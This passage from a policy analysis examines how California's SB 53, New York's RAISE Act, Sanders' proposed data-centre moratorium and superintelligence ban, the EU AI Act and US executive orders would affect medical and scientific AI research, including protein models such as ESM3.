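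Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it exempts accredited universities from the definition of a large developer when they are doing academic research. The exemption probably changes little, because few universities could spend $100 million training frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version follows SB 53 closely, with a revenue test of $500 million and no ban on release.

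### A moratorium with only warnings in its findings

Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214; U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026. The bill's text opens with two lists. The first consists mostly of alarming predictions by executives and scientists, and gives the net worth of several of them. The second quotes people who have asked for regulation or a pause. Dario Amodei appears in both lists, but neither includes his predictions about biology. Demis Hassabis's remark that AI will be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution appears among the warnings about catastrophe, though he might have meant it as good news.

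The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that meet certain conditions. The government would have to approve AI products as "safe and effective", the usual standard for drugs, before their release. AI's economic gains would have to reach workers. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and the communities affected could reject them. The only benefit the bill mentions is economic gain, which it would require to be shared before building resumes, and it mentions energy and climate only as areas of possible harm.

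The bill has no exemption for hospitals, universities or medical research. Its definition of an AI data centre covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". A site that does neither also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, is liquid-cooled and draws nearly 40 megawatts at full load. Researchers use it to study subjects including cancer, climate and fusion. On a plain reading of the bill, the laboratory could keep running Aurora but could not upgrade it or build its successor.

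The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Practically every country currently lacks such laws, including those where drug companies run their own AI research.

The delay to new medicines would depend mostly on how long the moratorium lasted. Existing data centres could keep working, and a chemist's specialised model needs only a tiny share of their computing power. Over time, though, a shortage would raise the price of computing, and drug researchers would have to bid against everyone else for it. Congress could end the moratorium at any time by passing the laws on the list, as the sponsor could reasonably point out, but a divided Congress might take years to agree on laws about jobs, wealth, energy and product approval all at once. The bill sets no date for the moratorium to end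 if Congress fails to pass them.

S. 4214 would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's electricity use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions, on site and off. The reports would give better evidence on AI and energy to researchers who now estimate these figures from shipments of servers.

### The superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September 2026, covers two kinds of system. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second as one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's short outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower bar for the first kind,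 including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The lower bar matters for medicine because a model that equals people at many tasks is much closer to what scientists already use.

The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article against the bill. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,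 to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

In the bill's press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason's article concludes from this that the bill would outlaw the models that frontier companies now sell. The inference is fair, and a prosecutor could make it too, but a press release does not determine what a statute means, and a court might require more than the sponsors' description.

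Separately, the bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. In their outline, Sanders and Casar also threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty".

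Neither these accounts of the bill nor the sponsors' outline mentions an exemption for medicine or research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". He is right about the pause, since most specialised models are far below 10^25 operations. But the ban on precursor traits may conflict with that hope, because the reported definition has no minimum size. ITIF's (2026) statement against the bill did not discuss which existing tools might have these traits.

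The sponsors would have a reason to leave out a medical exemption. A system that could destroy humanity would be no safer if a drug company ran it, and a developer could escape the ban by calling its project medical research. This argument is strong for superintelligence but much weaker for a trait such as the ability to help design a biological weapon. A modest protein tool might have that ability to some degree, and vetted access or required testing could address the risk.

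The bill has little chance in the current Congress, which Republicans control. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill, aimed at AI that builds better AI. That bill would be less of a threat to drug research, unless researchers use general models that can also do AI research, as the best ones increasingly can.

### Three cases under two texts

In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a model that generates new proteins. Training it took about 10^24 operations. The table shows how SB 53 and S. 5493 would apply to ESM3, to a small drug company that uses another developer's frontier model, and to a large frontier developer. The entries for S. 5493 are based on published descriptions of the bill.

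| | SB 53 | S. 5493 |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3, a specialised protein model | No duties | Outside the pause, but banned if it counts as helping to design biological weapons |
| Small drug company using a frontier model | No duties | Could not keep or run the model if the model has a listed trait |
| Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | All duties | New work pauses, then needs a charter and approval. Existing models with a listed trait are banned |

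ESM3 falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model for several reasons. Its training used about 1% of the computation that the law requires. Its data cover billions of proteins but are all of one kind, and it produces only proteins. A future model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on DNA, proteins, microscope images and the whole scientific literature would be harder to classify. It would meet the computing test, but a court would have to decide whether its data were "broad" and its output general. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year from January 2027, so the state could settle the question before anyone sues.

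The drug company has no duties because SB 53 applies to those who train frontier models, and the company has only rented one. Suppose it instead downloads a frontier model whose files are public and trains it a little more on its own chemistry results. The law counts the computing power used in both the original training and any later training, so the adapted model is still a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the drug company used very little, so it is probably not a frontier developer.

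Even if a court disagreed, the company would have few duties under SB 53. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish a basic report when it releases a model to others, listing items such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A company that kept the model in its own laboratory would not have to publish this report. It would still have to report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

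California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. The summary can come out on the day of release, so the law imposes no waiting period. The framework could still delay a release, because if a company has promised in it not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities until safeguards are ready, the state can now fine the company for breaking that promise. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

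SB 53 also affects vetted access for scientists. Giving outside researchers a model to use counts as deploying it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that gave ten chemists an unreleased model would have to publish a report on it before or when giving them access. The developer would lose some secrecy and spend a few days on the work. Its own scientists could use the model without a public report, although a large developer has to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

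S. 5493 reverses some of this. The smallest company in the example could commit a crime by running a model it did not build if it recklessly ignored the model's traits. A specialised protein model that SB 53 does not cover could be banned, while a much larger general model without any listed trait would only have to wait for the new department's rules. Much would depend on how good a model must be at helping with weapons before it "displays" that trait. A low threshold would cover many tools for designing proteins, while a high one would cover almost none.

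### Benefits with legal force

The EU's AI Act, like SB 53, describes AI's benefits in its opening. Its fourth recital names healthcare, energy, and efforts to limit climate change, among many other fields. Unlike SB 53, it also contains exemptions that follow from such benefits. The most important one covers AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company that builds a model to design molecules, and uses it for nothing else, would probably have no duties under the act.

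Because the European exemption covers only AI whose "sole" purpose is research, a general-purpose model that also writes letters and software cannot qualify. Its developer has to follow the act's rules for such models, which are stricter for those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The exemption therefore protects specialised research tools while leaving general models regulated, much as Aguirre would wish. Its limits are unclear in drug development. Software that chooses which patients can leave hospital during a trial is part of research, but it also affects their care, so a company might not want to rely on the exemption.

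Two narrower provisions of the act name more specific benefits. One lets developers reuse personal data in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, if their project serves a listed public interest, such as treating disease, limiting climate change or making energy more sustainable. The other lets national authorities allow a high-risk system into use before it has completed the normal checks, for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. Both exceptions require a use that an official can inspect, so a developer can't qualify just by saying that AI will cure diseases.

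President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI took the opposite approach to medical research tools. It required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, including their plans, security and safety test results. The threshold was 10^26 training operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, was well below the general threshold but about ten times the biological one.

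The reasoning was that a biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The same feature that makes ESM3 useful to drug researchers put it within the rule. A legislature could not simply exempt biological models for the sake of medicine and also act on warnings like Inglesby's about tools for designing viruses. The order required only reporting, so it would have meant some paperwork for a laboratory and delayed few experiments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could learn much about how the threshold worked.

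Biden's order also gave agencies small tasks related to some of AI's claimed benefits, each with a responsible official and a deadline. The Department of Energy had to report on how AI could improve electricity grid planning and operation and help provide clean power. The health department had to develop a strategy for regulating AI in drug development.

The Trump administration has relied more on programmes. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on them and give researchers AI agents to run experiments. Its priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials, and nuclear fission and fusion, but not wind or solar power. The order set deadlines of 60 days for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days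 for a first demonstration. An executive order cannot provide new money, so the mission's size depends on what Congress appropriates.

A programme like this fits the evidence on medicine fairly well. Drug researchers lack shared data and laboratory capacity, among other things, and a government can supply both without deciding anything about frontier models. But the mission also needs large computers, and S. 4214 would stop the laboratories from building or upgrading many of them. Congress could not easily adopt both policies without an exemption for science.

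Policy on childhood cancer takes the same approach on a smaller scale. In September 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to use AI in childhood cancer research, and the administration announced that it would double the yearly budget of a federal data-sharing project from $50 million to $100 million. Representative Michael McCaul of Texas, a longtime sponsor of childhood cancer laws, has his own bill on using AI for the disease. Because these cancers are rare, each hospital sees few cases, and a model has little data to learn from until someone pools the records. The most useful test of a bill in this area is whether it funds the pooling or only encourages it.

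### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The ban had exceptions for general laws and for state laws meant mainly to remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it, so a state could have kept many rules that helped developers while losing rules that restricted them. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1.

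Supporters argued mostly that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and help China. A later House bill, H.R. 5388, has the same emphasis. Its official purpose, as recorded in Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), is to "sustain American leadership" through a national framework and a temporary moratorium on certain state laws, with no mention of health or energy. The bill went to a dozen House committees and was still there at its last recorded action, in December 2025. That month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

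The supporters who brought up medicine were mainly outside Congress. One of them, Pandolfi, argued that state rules could duplicate the FDA's checks on medical devices. That is a reasonable case for overriding some state laws, but not for overriding SB 53, whose duties would hardly delay a drug, or every state law on AI.

A broad moratorium could also have hurt patients. California passed a law in 2024 that requires a doctor or another qualified professional, not an algorithm alone, to decide when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. It addresses much the same problem as Jim's case in Wisconsin. The House provision might or might not have blocked the law, because a judge would have had to interpret the exceptions. But insurers would have had an argument for ignoring the law, even though developing new medicines does not depend on exempting them from it.

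Congress can write a narrower override that replaces state rules only where a federal agency already checks the same product for the same risk. SB 53 already has a similar provision for incident reports. The state may designate an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and a developer can then follow that rule instead of the state's.

### What findings can do in court

California's Supreme Court held in *People v. Canty* (2004) that statements of purpose outside the state's permanent codes can guide judges but do not create rights or widen a law. SB 53's findings are statements of this kind. The EU's Court of Justice has likewise held that recitals cannot justify departing from a law's provisions.

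Findings could still matter in a close case. Suppose California's attorney general fined the maker of the large biology model described above. The company's lawyers would cite the findings on medicine and balance to argue for a narrow reading of "foundation model". The state would cite the finding on biological attacks and the clause requiring courts to read the act liberally. Both sides would be quoting the law accurately, and the judge would probably rely more on the wording of the definition itself.

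A precise finding can have more effect. When Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990, it included a finding that 43 million Americans were disabled. Nine years later, in *Sutton v. United Air Lines*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the act protected two pilots with poor eyesight that glasses fully corrected. The court ruled against the pilots, reasoning that Congress could not have meant to include everyone with a correctable condition because the number would then be well over 100 million. Congress rejected the ruling in 2008 and deleted the figure from the act.

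A judge could not use the phrase "advances in medicine" to reject one reading of a duty, because it contains no number or limit that would conflict with that reading. A finding that frontier models had shortened drug development by a stated amount might carry more weight, but the evidence from phase II trials and companies' own timelines would not support such a figure today.

### Has benefit language changed any duties?

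The two California bills offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. They had the same author and nearly the same sentence about medicine but imposed very different duties, so that sentence cannot explain the difference. The changes that the Assembly committee listed, such as lower fines and fewer audits, also have no particular connection with medicine, since they help a company whatever its model is used for.

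Benefit arguments may still have influenced SB 53 before anyone drafted it. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him, and the committee's analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 because she feared it would harm academic research and small developers. Her concern was for science and innovation in general. Its influence would be hard to separate from that of large companies' lobbying, the governor's own views and the veto, which had already shown which duties he would not accept.

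A senator can add a finding about cures to reassure colleagues without giving up any of the bill's duties. An opponent gains more from an exemption than from such a finding. An earlier version of SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0, but there is no sign that anyone voted for it because of its line about medicine.

The EU's AI Act is the clearest case of a benefit changing a law. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no general exemption for research. Governments and members of the European Parliament added one during negotiations. Recital 25 of the final act says that the law should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research, and that it is "therefore" necessary to exclude systems made only for research. The recital was written to justify a decision negotiators had already made, so it may leave out other motives. But it connects a stated benefit to a particular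 exemption, which SB 53's finding about medicine does not do.
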